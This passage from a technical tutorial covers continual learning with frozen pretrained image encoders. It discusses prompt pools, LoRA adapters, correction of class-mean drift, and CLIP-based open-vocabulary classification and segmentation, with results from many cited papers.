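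Lesort and colleagues trained eight kinds of classifier on all of CIFAR-100 at once, using a small frozen network pretrained on the ten concepts of CIFAR-10. The best of them, SLDA, reached 26.44%. With a network of the same kind pretrained on CIFAR-100 itself, all eight scored between 60% and 64%. The second network had an unfair advantage because it had already learned the test concepts, but the first network's scores were low even without that comparison. The classifiers failed despite learning all the concepts at once, so changing the continual-learning method would not have helped. The researchers dropped CIFAR-100 from their incremental experiments for this reason.

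Better pretraining raises the accuracy that a classifier on frozen features can reach. *Unlocking Prototype Potential* (2026) tests four frozen encoders with a method that trains only the concepts' representatives. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 gave the best results, and iBOT, which was also pretrained without labels, gave the worst. McDonnell and colleagues state that their method depends completely on a good general-purpose encoder.

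Continuing to train the encoder does not always give higher accuracy than freezing it. In the *CIFNet* experiments, a method that starts from pretrained weights and keeps training the encoder had the highest average and final accuracy on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, ACIL and another closed-form classifier on a frozen encoder had the highest average accuracy.

A low score doesn't by itself mean that the features are poor, because a simple classifier can miss distinctions that they contain. Comparing the simple classifier with a more flexible one on the same features, and then with joint training of the whole network, helps show whether the classifier or the frozen encoder is limiting accuracy. In McDonnell and colleagues' results on Cars, replacing class means with ridge regression after projection raised accuracy from 37.7% to 66.0%, so class means had missed information in the features worth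 at least 28 points. Joint training of the whole network reached 86.9%. The remaining 21 points are an estimate of the accuracy lost by freezing the encoder, though a better classifier might recover some of them. On CUB, the same two gaps are 3.6 and 1.8 points, so training the encoder has little left to add.

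## Prompts, adapters and other parts that still train

On the car photographs in the last section, the best classifier on frozen features scored about 21 points below a fully trained network. Many methods try to close such gaps by training small parts added inside or around the pretrained network. Their papers usually describe the backbone as frozen, which is true of the pretrained weights. But the added parts help compute the features, so an image's feature can change after each session, and the guarantees that come with fixed features no longer hold.

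### Prompt pools

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A prompt is a handful of extra tokens whose values come from training instead of from the image. The network processes them together with the patches, so they change the feature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning*, built L2P on this idea. For CIFAR-100, it keeps a pool of ten prompts of five tokens each and names an image as follows:

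1. The untouched encoder processes the image without any prompt. The resulting feature is the query.
2. Each prompt has a key, a learned list of numbers as long as the query. The system picks the five prompts whose keys have the highest cosine similarity to the query.
3. The encoder processes the image again, this time with the chosen prompts in front of the patches.
4. An output layer trained by gradient descent names the image.

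Prompts and keys together add 46,080 parameters, or 0.05% of the network. The classification loss updates the chosen prompts, while a separate loss term pulls their keys towards the query. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) points out that the classification loss never reaches the keys directly. The keys therefore group images by appearance, whether or not the matching prompt helps classify them.

Forgetting can return because sessions share prompts. On a stream of five different datasets, a single prompt shared by all sessions gave 51.96% accuracy, and accuracy on earlier sessions fell by 26.60 points on average. With the full prompt pool, accuracy was 81.14% and the fall was 4.64 points. The pretrained weights were frozen in both runs, so the extra forgetting came from changes to the prompt and the output layer. The pool protects less when sessions resemble each other. On CIFAR-100, images from different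 sessions mostly used the same prompts, so later sessions kept changing prompts that earlier concepts relied on. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this prompt-level forgetting in *DRL*.

Giving each session its own prompt prevents overwriting, but the system must then predict which session an image belongs to. In *Multiple Queries with Multiple Keys*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the usual matching chose the right prompt for only 45.15% of images on ImageNet-R with ten sessions. Accuracy on the mismatched images was 62.06%, and it rose to 88.68% when the researchers substituted the right prompt by hand.

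Better matching would probably recover less than those 27 points, because choosing the right prompt by hand requires the session label, which also narrows down the answer. After the swap, the mismatched images did better than the images that had received the right prompt from the start, which suggests that the label itself helped. *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* (2024) finds that prompt selection mechanisms collapse towards ordinary fine-tuning of a few added parameters, and that a simple baseline without prompt selection matches most methods that use it.

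Two methods reduce the harm from choosing the wrong prompt. Tu and colleagues run the encoder once with each session's prompt and compare the results with a separate key for every concept. This raised the matching rate by more than 30%, but the computation per image grows with the number of sessions. *Consistent Prompting for Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2024) trains the classifier with randomly chosen prompts, so that it can still name an image correctly when the prompt is wrong.

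### Adapters and low-rank modules

An adapter is a small network inserted into the encoder's layers. It usually compresses its input to a few numbers and expands it again. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, adds a correction to an existing weight matrix:

W = W₀ + UV

W₀ is the frozen matrix, and U and V are narrow matrices that training adjusts. If W₀ is 768 × 768, it has 589,824 entries, while U and V at rank 4 have 6,144 together. Although training changes few numbers, they affect how the encoder processes every image, including images of old concepts.

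If all sessions train the same module, each one overwrites part of what the previous sessions learned. Recognition of concepts from pretraining can also get worse. In *You CAN Teach an Old Model New Tricks*, Han, Moon and Lee (2026) trained a LoRA module that improved image search in a specialised collection but lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 64.4% to 52.4%. An evaluation that tests only the new collection's concepts would miss this loss. Their remedy is to keep the original feature, train a second one beside it, and add the two similarity scores with adjustable weights. Setting the second weight to zero restores the original scores exactly.

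Training a new module for each session and then freezing it avoids overwriting earlier learning, but it takes more computation. EASE, for example, needs the features from every module, so it must run each image through the encoder once for every session. *Miles* avoids most of this extra computation by placing its modules beside the encoder. They take the encoder's intermediate results as input, so the encoder runs only once per image.

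Separate modules create another difficulty, because each has its own feature space. A class mean computed with the first session's module can't be compared directly with a feature from the fourth session's module. *LSA-PAST* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2026) passes the current session's images through all the earlier modules, which gives new concepts a mean in every feature space. It can't do the reverse for old concepts because their images are gone, so it has to estimate their means in the new space, as do methods that keep changing a single module.

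### The drift of a class mean

Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, define the drift of concept c in session t as the difference between its true mean after the session and its true mean before:

Δ_c = μ_c(t) − μ_c(t−1)

Both means use the same images of the concept, one with embeddings from the new version of the encoder and the other with embeddings from the old version. The length of Δ_c is the size of the drift.

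In the earlier two-number example, the otter mean was (1, 0.5), the beaver mean was (0, 1.5), and otter B was at (1, 1). Suppose a session on badgers changes a shared module and moves every feature by (−0.6, 0.6). Otter B is now at (0.4, 1.6), which is 1.25 from the stored otter mean and 0.41 from the stored beaver mean, so the system classifies it as a beaver. The features still separate the two animals as well as before, and only the stored means are out of date. Adding (−0.6, 0.6) to both means corrects the error.

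The system has no otter photographs left from which to measure this movement. Most recent methods estimate it from the current session's images:

1. Keep a copy of the encoder, with its modules, from before the session.
2. After training, encode the current images with both copies.
3. Fit a map A that turns the old features into the new ones, by minimising Σ‖A f_old − f_new‖² plus a penalty on large entries in A.
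4. Replace each stored mean μ_c with Aμ_c. If the system also stores covariances, replace Σ_c with AΣ_cAᵀ.

This assumes that otter features moved in the same way as badger features. If training pushed badger features in a different direction, the map will move the otter mean to the wrong place, and the errors accumulate over sessions. Xu and Krawczyk also object to fitting the map only after training. They learn two maps during the session, one from old features to new and one from new to old, and add a penalty when applying one after the other does not return the original feature.

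Rao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, measured how much correction improves accuracy. They trained one shared LoRA module through ten sessions and, after each one, retrained the output layer on artificial features drawn from the stored means and covariances. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for an encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The partly nonlinear correction adds a small neural network to the linear map, and the movement penalty discourages the module from changing the features of the current images.

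| Method | CUB-200 (birds) | Cars | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared module, no correction | 76.57 | 54.53 | 83.14 | 68.56 |
| Linear correction | 71.49 | 46.78 | 87.45 | 76.85 |
| Partly nonlinear correction | 78.65 | 74.07 | 88.69 | 77.05 |
| Movement penalty only | 86.75 | 75.62 | 88.03 | 74.04 |
| Penalty and partly nonlinear correction | 85.85 | 79.91 | 90.98 | 79.54 |
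| RanPAC | 85.82 | 53.84 | 90.09 | 72.62 |
| Joint training | 88.43 | 83.79 | 93.56 | 82.74 |

Linear correction gained four points on CIFAR-100 and eight on ImageNet-R, but lost five on birds and eight on cars, probably because each session brings too few images. About 600 bird photographs or 800 car photographs are not enough to fit a map with 589,824 entries reliably. When Rao and colleagues fitted the map with extra unlabelled images from other sources, linear correction reached 77.02% on birds and 73.01% on cars.

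On birds, the penalty alone beat the partly nonlinear correction by eight points, so preventing the features from moving worked better than correcting the movement afterwards. RanPAC, which stops changing its features after the first session, came within a point of the penalty. Its low score on cars is less informative, because McDonnell and colleagues reached 66.0% on cars with the same classifier and a completely frozen encoder, so the two studies probably used different pretrained weights.

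### Encoding the same images twice

A tester can check whether features move without knowing anything about a method's design:

1. Before a session, choose a fixed set of images of earlier concepts and store their features. The features must come from the whole system, including any prompts and modules, with random cropping switched off.
2. After the session, encode the same files again.
3. Compute the relative change, r = √(Σ‖f_after − f_before‖² / Σ‖f_before‖²).
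4. Classify the images once with the stored class means and once with means recomputed from the old training images, using the same candidate list.

If the encoder is completely frozen, r is zero apart from rounding error. If the features keep the same length, r = 0.32 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between old and new features. For a prompt pool, the tester should also record which prompts each image received, because a feature can change when a prompt changes or when the system picks a different one.

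The fourth step shows whether the movement affects accuracy. If recomputing the means raises accuracy, the stored means were out of date, and drift correction could recover some of the loss. Otherwise, stale means are not the problem. The tester may keep old images to recompute the means, even though the system being tested is not allowed to keep them.

The images should show the earlier concepts themselves. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measured r for a language model that learned seven tasks in a row. Forgetting of a task correlated strongly with the change on that task's own inputs (rank correlation 0.85), but not with the change on general mathematics and code. One method froze every transformer weight and trained only a separate memory table, yet the model's internal features for general mathematics still changed by 26%, compared with 97% for one shared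 LoRA module. Image encoders may drift by different amounts, but the result shows why the test is needed even when a method claims to freeze the backbone.

### Adapting once, then freezing

First-session adaptation avoids repeated drift by training the encoder only on the first batch of concepts. *First Session Adaptation* (Panos, Kobe and colleagues, 2023) starts from a small network pretrained on ImageNet and trains about 20,500 parameters that scale and shift its activations. It then freezes the whole network and classifies with class means and a shared covariance. The table compares the method's final accuracy (%) with that of the same classifier on the unadapted network, and with that of adapting on all the data at once.

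| Dataset | Untouched | Adapted in session 1 | Adapted on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.9 | 75.9 | 93.1 |
| dSprites (position of a drawn shape) | 20.6 | 76.9 | 98.5 |
| Aircraft | 41.3 | 55.9 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| CORe50 (household objects) | 82.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |

The gains are largest on images that look least like ImageNet photographs. In a few-shot stream on CUB-200, adaptation slightly lowered accuracy, from 63.2% to 62.9%. Adapting too much also lowers accuracy. When Panos and colleagues trained all the weights on the first ten CIFAR-100 concepts, final accuracy was 62.8%, five points below that of the unadapted network.

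Features change only once under this scheme, so class means stay valid if the system computes them after the adaptation. The tester has to recompute any means of known concepts that date from before it. The features may also suit the first batch better than later ones. To test this, Panos and colleagues started CIFAR-100 with sea animals, with devices and furniture, or with vehicles. Final accuracy was between 66.1% and 67.9%, against 57.4% without adaptation, so the choice of first batch mattered little. They warn that the method is unsuitable when later sessions bring a quite different kind of image, such as numbers after natural photographs.

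Papers don't always make clear that an encoder has gone through this step. *Integrating Task-Specific and Universal Adapters for Pre-Trained Model-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) makes it clear by listing RanPAC under first-session adaptation and SimpleCIL separately.

### When adaptation pays

*Hyperbolic Prototype Routing for Rehearsal-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhao, Liu and Chen, 2026) compares adapted encoders with an unmodified one, all starting from the same vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table gives final accuracy in per cent after ten sessions.

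| Method | What trains | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL | nothing in the encoder | 81.27 | 82.28 |
| L2P | prompt pool | 84.82 | 71.98 |
| CODA-Prompt | weighted prompts | 86.69 | 75.45 |
| SD-LoRA | low-rank modules | 87.62 | 72.69 |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 66.26 | 55.29 |
| HyPro-QV (their own method) | one low-rank module per session | 89.68 | 88.13 |

On CIFAR-100, prompts and low-rank modules beat the untouched encoder by four to six points, but on birds they scored seven to ten points below it. The pretrained features probably separate bird species well already, and each species has only about 30 training images, so further training has little room to improve the features and could easily make them worse.

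The bird results don't show that adaptation itself is harmful, because the methods also use different classifiers. L2P trains its output layer by gradient descent, while SimpleCIL and HyPro classify with class means. HyPro beat the untouched encoder by six points on birds, according to the researchers who designed HyPro. A fair test of adaptation would use the same classifier on adapted and untouched features, as Panos and colleagues did.

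Other results also suggest that adaptation helps most on unfamiliar images. In the *CL-LoRA* (2025) experiments, RanPAC was more accurate on CIFAR-100, but a method that kept training low-rank modules did clearly better on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard networks tend to misclassify.

Panos and colleagues predict the benefit of adaptation before any training by encoding the new images and a sample of ImageNet with the unadapted network and taking the smallest cosine distance between the two sets. Datasets at a greater distance tended to gain more from adaptation. They also compared a large unadapted network of 348 million weights with a small adapted one of about 4 million. The large network scored higher on CIFAR-100 (87.1% against 70.9%), where its distance was 0.2, and lower on SVHN (43.6% against 51.3%), where its distance was 0.6.

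The distance is only a rough guide. At a distance of 0.3, the large network won on DomainNet, a mixture of photographs, clip art and sketches, but lost on Aircraft. It is safer to hold back some of the first session's images and use them to compare the same classifier fitted to adapted and untouched features. That comparison covers only the first batch of concepts, so a tester who adapts the encoder should still keep the untouched one as a baseline for the whole run.

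## Using a text encoder to name new concepts

The classifiers described so far need labelled images of a concept before they can recognise it. CLIP needs only the concept's name, because its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images. Training raised the cosine similarity between the features of an image and its caption, and lowered it for mismatched pairs. Both encoders produce features of the same length, so a system can compare an image directly with a written name.

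### How CLIP chooses a name

The system puts each name on the candidate list into a template such as "a photo of an otter", and the text encoder turns the sentence into a feature t_c. The image encoder turns the photograph into a feature v. The probability of name c is then

p_c = exp(100 · cos(v, t_c)) / Σ_j exp(100 · cos(v, t_j))

where the sum runs over every name on the candidate list. The text feature plays the same role as a class mean in the nearest-class-mean classifier, except that it comes from a sentence instead of photographs.

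Suppose the list has three names and the photograph shows an otter.

| Name | Cosine similarity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| otter | 0.27 | 88% |
| beaver | 0.25 | 12% |
| badger | 0.21 | 0.2% |

The similarities differ by only a few hundredths, and the factor of 100, which CLIP learned during pretraining, turns these small gaps into clear differences in probability. Without it, the three probabilities would be 34%, 34% and 32%. The top choice would be the same, but the probabilities would be useless to some of the systems below, which need to decide how far to trust CLIP.

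Adding a concept requires only its name, for which the text encoder computes one more feature without any training. If the new name is "mink" and its similarity to the otter photograph is 0.28, the probability of mink is 70% and that of otter drops to 26%, so the system now misclassifies the photograph. Otter is still more probable than beaver by the same ratio as before, because neither name's similarity to the photograph has changed.

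### Continual-CLIP, a run with no training

Thengane, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP Model Is an Efficient Continual Learner*, ran the standard benchmarks this way with a system they called Continual-CLIP. They froze both encoders, trained nothing, and tested after each session on the concepts introduced so far. The table compares Continual-CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent, with the best final accuracy among the trained methods they list.

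| Sessions | Average incremental accuracy | Final accuracy | Best trained method, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.17 | 66.72 | 65.22 |
| 20 | 75.95 | 66.72 | 62.55 |
| 50 | 76.49 | 66.72 | 59.76 |

Continual-CLIP's final accuracy is the same in all three runs because the last test always uses the same images and the same 100 names. Its average accuracy rises with the number of sessions because the early tests have fewer names. The trained methods get worse with more sessions.

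The comparison favoured CLIP, and Thengane and colleagues warn that its pretraining data may have included some of the test concepts. The 66.72% therefore reflects what CLIP learned in pretraining, not during the run. It is most useful as a baseline, since a method that starts from CLIP and trains on thousands of labelled images should at least beat CLIP without that training.

Fine-tuning CLIP without protection against forgetting made it less accurate than frozen CLIP. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this on the same CIFAR-100 streams in *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*. Final accuracy was 53.23% after ten sessions, 43.13% after 20 and 18.89% after 50, against about 66% for frozen CLIP. Hu and colleagues' comparison showed that classifiers trained on CLIP's frozen image features do much better.

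### Three candidate lists

A softmax layer has one output for each concept it has been taught, so its candidate list is fixed. With a text encoder, the tester can put any names on the list, and that choice determines what the score measures.

| Candidate list | Question that the test answers |
|---|---|
| Names taught so far | Does the system still recognise earlier concepts as new ones arrive? |
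| Taught and unseen names together | Can it also name things that nobody has taught it, without favouring the taught names? |
| A large open vocabulary | Can it find the right name among hundreds or thousands? |

Most class-incremental papers classify among the names taught so far. *From Class-Centric to Joint Class-Property Modeling in CLIP-Based Continual Learning* (2026) uses the usual form, a softmax over the concepts of all sessions up to the current one. This list is easy to run and suits a system whose users only ask about taught concepts, but it gives no information about unseen ones.

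Adding unseen names to the list of possible answers can change which method scores higher. Suppose a linear classifier has been taught 20 of CIFAR-100's concepts and recognises 95% of their test images when the list contains only those 20. If the test covers all 100 concepts, the classifier scores 19% because it has no output for the other 80, while frozen CLIP scores about 67%. In *Continual Learning in Open-vocabulary Classification with Complementary Memory Systems*, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2023) taught several datasets in five stages, each with a fifth of the concepts, and tested on all of the concepts every time. A linear classifier on frozen CLIP features was more accurate than CLIP on taught concepts, but its accuracy was close to 0% on the rest, where CLIP did much better.

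The proportion of unseen names also matters. In another test, Zhu, Lyu and colleagues first taught eight datasets with 1,034 concepts in total. One list then combined all the taught names with 100 unseen ones, so 91% of its names were taught. Another combined a fifth of the taught names with 100 unseen ones, so about two thirds were taught. A system that favours taught names loses less accuracy on the first list than on the second.

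Scores usually fall steeply when the open vocabulary is large. *kNN-CLIP* (Gui, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports results for FC-CLIP, a model that uses CLIP to label the regions of a picture. On scenes from the ADE20K collection, FC-CLIP scored 34.1 with 150 names and 14.8 with 847, on a scale explained below. Part of that drop occurs because the longer test also scores the additional concepts, which tend to be rare. To isolate the effect of the list, a tester should score the same 150 concepts with each list. Long lists also tend to contain near-synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch", which the tester has to merge or accept as equivalent answers.

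Frozen CLIP should run on whichever list the tester uses, with the same spellings and template. The report should give accuracy separately for taught and unseen concepts.

### Losing names that the run never taught

Fine-tuning can damage a model's recognition of concepts that no session covers, as the LoRA module of Han and colleagues did on ImageNet. *Mind the Interference*, by Tang, Tian and colleagues, calls this forward forgetting, and uses backward forgetting for damage to concepts taught in earlier sessions.

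In *Don't Stop Learning*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on about 597,000 objects of 80 kinds, cropped from the COCO photographs. They then tested it on those 80 kinds and, to measure zero-shot accuracy, on 351 ImageNet concepts, using only the names. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| What trained | 80 taught concepts | 351 ImageNet concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.36 | 62.62 |
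| Both encoders | 74.21 | 44.17 |
| Image encoder only | 74.11 | 38.84 |
| Text encoder only | 64.86 | 56.44 |
| Both encoders, with replayed vocabulary | 72.82 | 62.03 |

Fine-tuning both encoders gained 49 points on the taught concepts and lost 18 on the others. In the fourth row, the image encoder was frozen, but zero-shot accuracy still fell by six points because the text features changed. A paper that describes its image encoder as frozen should also say whether the text encoder was trained.

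**Replayed vocabulary.** CLIP's training images are private and far too numerous to store, so Ding and colleagues replay text instead of old images, in a method called VR-LwF:

1. Draw ten random words from CLIP's vocabulary and string them together into a nonsense sentence. Make 100 of these for each batch of training images.
2. For each image, compute the softmax probabilities of the 100 sentences twice, once with the old model and once with the one in training.
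3. Add a penalty for the difference between the two sets of probabilities to the ordinary training loss.

The nonsense sentences stand in for all the names that someone might ask about later. Ding and colleagues justify ignoring grammar with a small test, in which the original CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 69% of images, and for 54% after they shuffled the words of every caption. Much of the meaning therefore survives without word order.

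The last row of the table shows that the penalty preserved almost all of the zero-shot accuracy and lowered accuracy on the taught concepts by little more than a point. When they taught the 80 concepts in eight sessions, zero-shot accuracy finished at 63.91% with the penalty, slightly above the original model's, and at 50.01% with plain fine-tuning.

**ZSCL.** Zheng and colleagues tested the same problem over a longer run of eleven datasets with 1,201 concepts, including aircraft models, textures, satellite images, flowers and handwritten digits. After each dataset they tested on all eleven. Their Transfer score covers only the tests that took place before a dataset's own training. If a(j, i) is the accuracy on dataset i after the system has learned dataset j, then

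Transfer = the average over i = 2 … 11 of [ the mean of a(j, i) over all j < i ]

Compared with frozen CLIP, plain fine-tuning raised final accuracy on the eleven datasets from 65.3% to 77.3% but lowered the Transfer score from 69.4 to 44.6. After only one session on aircraft, accuracy on Caltech101, a set of mostly everyday objects, fell from 88.4% to 67.1%.

Their remedy, ZSCL, shows unlabelled reference images and unrelated sentences to both the model and the original CLIP, and penalises differences between the two models' similarity scores. It also averages the model's weights during training and penalises large changes to them. With ZSCL, Transfer was 68.1 and final accuracy 83.6%.

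In a simplified version of the method, using the original CLIP as the teacher gave a Transfer score of 56.8. Using the model from the previous session gave only 53.9, probably because each session's errors pass on to the next. The reference images came from ImageNet, but captioned web images worked about as well (57.2 against 56.8). This makes it less likely that the ImageNet images helped by refreshing the tested concepts, even though ImageNet covers many of the same objects as the test datasets.

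The Transfer score can mislead in two ways. It leaves out the first dataset, so it depends on the order of the datasets even for a model that never changes. Frozen CLIP scores 69.4 when the hard aircraft dataset comes first and 65.4 when cars come first, so a method's Transfer score means little without frozen CLIP's score in the same order. The test also supplies the dataset label, which limits the candidate names to those from one dataset. A system that strongly prefers taught names can still score well, because none of the candidates are taught names.

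**Prompts on a frozen CLIP.** Tang and colleagues added L2P's prompt pool to a frozen CLIP and trained the prompts on the eleven datasets. The Transfer score was 53.2, while they measured an average of 68.7 for untouched CLIP on the same datasets. The prompts enter the same attention calculation as the image patches, and since the attention weights must sum to one, any weight on a prompt takes weight away from the image. Their own method, DIKI, computes the learned contribution separately and adds it to the result. It also estimates how closely each test image resembles the datasets learned so far, and shrinks the contribution when the resemblance is weak. Its Transfer score was 68.7, the same as untouched CLIP's average.

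### A narrower vocabulary in segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a concept to every pixel. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU) across all concepts. A concept's IoU is the number of pixels the system correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that belong to it, are assigned to it, or both. If a cat covers 100 pixels and the system labels 80 pixels as cat, 60 of them correctly, the IoU is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 50%.

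Gui and colleagues started with FC-CLIP, already trained on the COCO Panoptic dataset, and continued training it on ADE20K's 150 concepts in sessions of different sizes. They made one pass through the data. The table gives mIoU in points.

| System | COCO Panoptic | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| FC-CLIP before further training | 63.7 | 34.1 |
| After sessions of 5 concepts | 43.0 | 28.9 |
| After sessions of 10 concepts | 38.9 | 27.7 |
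| After sessions of 30 concepts | 39.6 | 26.3 |
| kNN-CLIP, no training | 65.5 | 41.3 |

The losses are about 24 points on COCO Panoptic and 6 on ADE20K. The ADE20K loss is more surprising because the model was learning that dataset. Gui and colleagues attribute it to forgetting between sessions. They treat the COCO loss as a narrowing of the model's open vocabulary, but FC-CLIP was trained on COCO, so much of the loss is ordinary forgetting of known concepts. The experiment also used plain training with no protection against forgetting, and a better training method would probably lose less.

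kNN-CLIP leaves the model alone and adds a database. For each labelled region it stores a feature from a frozen DINOv2 encoder, together with the region's name. When CLIP is unsure about a region at test time, the system finds the 16 most similar stored regions and uses their names. On ADE20K this gained seven points.

Gui and colleagues describe the result as zero forgetting, because a stored region is always its own nearest neighbour. That argument applies only to regions already in the database. A new photograph of an old concept can still be matched to the wrong neighbours as entries are added, just as it can be given the wrong name when the candidate list grows. The database also slows inference. FC-CLIP processed 2.86 ADE20K images per second without it and 1.31 with it. A faster approximate search lost nearly all of the database's gain on that dataset.

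### A frozen CLIP beside a second model

Several image classifiers combine a frozen CLIP, which handles any name, with a second model that learns the taught concepts. A rule sets the weight of each model.

Zhu, Lyu and colleagues store the CLIP feature of every training image and fit linear classifiers to these features. To weight the classifiers against CLIP, they add up the probabilities CLIP gives to the taught names on the list. If "otter" and "beaver" are taught and "badger" is not, the taught names have 99.8% of the probability for the otter photograph in the first example, so the prediction comes almost entirely from the learned classifiers. For a badger photograph with similarities of 0.22 to otter, 0.21 to beaver and 0.26 to badger, the taught names have 2%, so the prediction comes almost entirely from CLIP.

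The rule fails when CLIP mistakes a badger for an otter, because the decision then goes to a classifier that was not trained on badgers. It also becomes more biased towards taught names as they make up more of the list. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen concepts fell as more concepts were taught, and that ZSCL beat their system on the list in which 91% of the names were taught.

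AnytimeCL sets the weights name by name. Zhu, Gong and Hoiem, in *Anytime Continual Learning for Open Vocabulary Classification*, train a copy of the last block of CLIP's image encoder, keep the text features fixed, and combine the copy with the original:

P(y) = α(y) · P_tuned(y) + (1 − α(y)) · P_original(y), with α(y) = c_tuned(y) / (c_tuned(y) + c_original(y))

Here c(y) is a running estimate of each model's accuracy on concept y. The system updates it with each new training image before training on that image, so the tuned copy cannot score well by memorising. If the tuned copy correctly identifies 90% of otters and the original 60%, the copy's weight α for "otter" is 0.6. For an unseen name, α is 0 and the system uses only the original's score. Training also includes an "other" option, which teaches the copy to give every name a low score when the right one is missing from the list.

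The table compares these systems on the eleven datasets, in the order that starts with aircraft. The figures for L2P and DIKI come from Tang and colleagues, whose frozen CLIP scored slightly lower than the one in the first row.

| System | Transfer | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 44.6 | 77.3 |
| L2P on CLIP | 53.2 | 82.0 |
| ZSCL | 68.1 | 83.6 |
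| DIKI | 68.7 | 85.1 |
| Frozen CLIP with stored features (TreeProbe) | 69.3 | 85.5 |
| AnytimeCL | 69.4 | 85.8 |

AnytimeCL's perfect Transfer score follows from its design. Before AnytimeCL trains on a dataset, nearly every name on that dataset's list is unseen, so only the original CLIP makes predictions. Zhu, Gong and Hoiem make the same point and add that a simple rule for switching between the two models is effective on this benchmark. Lists that mix taught and unseen names are the harder test, and AnytimeCL did better on them than the system by Zhu, Lyu and colleagues.

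Both systems keep data from every training image. AnytimeCL compresses this data to about 5 KB per image, compared with 150 KB for the image itself, and loses 0.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100. Keeping this data may suit a shop with its own photographs, but it breaks the rules of a benchmark that forbids stored examples. TAP also combines text and image evidence, and it follows those rules.

A system can also leave both encoders unchanged and adjust only the vectors that represent the names. *Learning to Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023) uses labelled images to learn a better input vector for each taught name. Accuracy on new concepts, which the system names from text alone, was 74.2%, the same as for the original CLIP. *CoLeCLIP* (2024) freezes both encoders, trains a small module on the text side, and stores the refined text features in a vocabulary that grows with each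 session. Improving the vectors for taught names may still lead the system to give those names to images of unseen concepts, which only a test with taught and unseen names in the same list would reveal.

### Segmentation with image averages instead of names

Muralidhara, Stricker and Schuster (2026), in *SAILS*, do without the text encoder. Their system works as follows:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general tool for finding regions, cuts the picture into parts without naming them. The system merges the fragments into whole objects.
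2. A frozen network pretrained on ImageNet turns each region into a feature.
3. The system gives the region the name of the closest class mean, or labels it as background if the cosine similarity is below 0.5.
4. Concepts whose regions vary a lot get five means instead of one.

On PASCAL VOC, with 20 kinds of object and a background, SAILS scored 57.96 mIoU however the concepts were divided into sessions. The best trained method ranged from 29.15 with one concept per session to 51.83 with two. Joint training reached 80.12, so a frozen system that forgets nothing can still be 22 points behind. Most of the remaining errors come from naming the regions. When Muralidhara and colleagues replaced SAM's regions with the correct ones, the version with a single mean per concept rose only from 54.43 to 56.18.

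When CLIP named the same regions, the score was 35.97. CLIP called a patch of sky around a plane "aeroplane" and the grass around a sheep "cow", apparently because it judged the surroundings or the outline instead of the region. SAILS uses a different network and learns from labelled examples, so this is not a clean test of names against images.

A longer candidate list generally makes the test harder, but in segmentation, learning a new concept can raise the score on an older one even when nothing about the older concept has changed. After SAILS learned "train", its IoU for "bus" rose from 86.47 to 88.16. Pixels wrongly labelled as bus lower the IoU for "bus", and some of those pixels belonged to trains, which previously had no label of their own.

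### Where names fail

CLIP recognises some kinds of things from their names far more accurately than others. The table, from Zheng and colleagues, compares CLIP's accuracy (%) on each dataset using names alone with its accuracy after training on only that dataset.

| Dataset | Names alone | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 24.3 | 62.0 |
| Textures | 44.6 | 79.5 |
| Satellite images | 54.9 | 98.9 |
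| Handwritten digits | 59.4 | 99.6 |
| Car models | 64.7 | 89.6 |
| Dishes of food | 88.5 | 92.7 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 89.0 | 94.7 |

Text encoders do worst on fine-grained types whose names are codes. "F-16A/B" doesn't describe the plane's shape, and a template that adds "a type of aircraft" only separates it from things that are not aircraft. Dog breeds are also fine-grained, but text encoders do better on them because people post many captioned pictures of dogs.

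A low score can have causes other than the name. CLIP reads handwritten digits badly even though every digit has a common name, which suggests that the link between such images and their names is weak. If the class-mean probe from the overlap checks shows that the features already distinguish the concepts, the names are the weak part. For aircraft, class means on CLIP features reached 48.09% accuracy in Hu and colleagues' comparison, about twice the accuracy from names, though the two results may come from different CLIP weights.

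Ordinary words can be ambiguous names for concepts. CLIP's developers changed ImageNet's "nail" to "metal nail" because CLIP matched "nail" to fingernails. Thengane and colleagues tested three published sets of ImageNet names with the same images and template, and final accuracy ranged from 63.97% to 66.58%. A two-point gap between two papers may therefore come from the wording of the names.

Words missing from the text encoder's training data are the hardest case to notice, because the encoder still produces a feature for them and nothing in the output marks it as meaningless. If a shop calls a new lamp "LX-40", for example, the lamp will score badly or be matched to unrelated photographs. The tester can replace the code with a description, such as "a tall brass lamp with a round shade", or represent the lamp by the average feature of a few photographs.

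Similarity scores for image averages and names have different scales, so they can't be compared directly on one candidate list. An image usually matches its correct name with a cosine of about 0.2 to 0.3, but two photographs of different things can easily score higher. If the lamp is the only concept with an image average, the model will probably label photographs of otters as the lamp too. The tester has to rescale one set of scores using the tuning concepts, then check how often images of other concepts are still labeled as the lamp.

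## Teaching new words to captioning and language models

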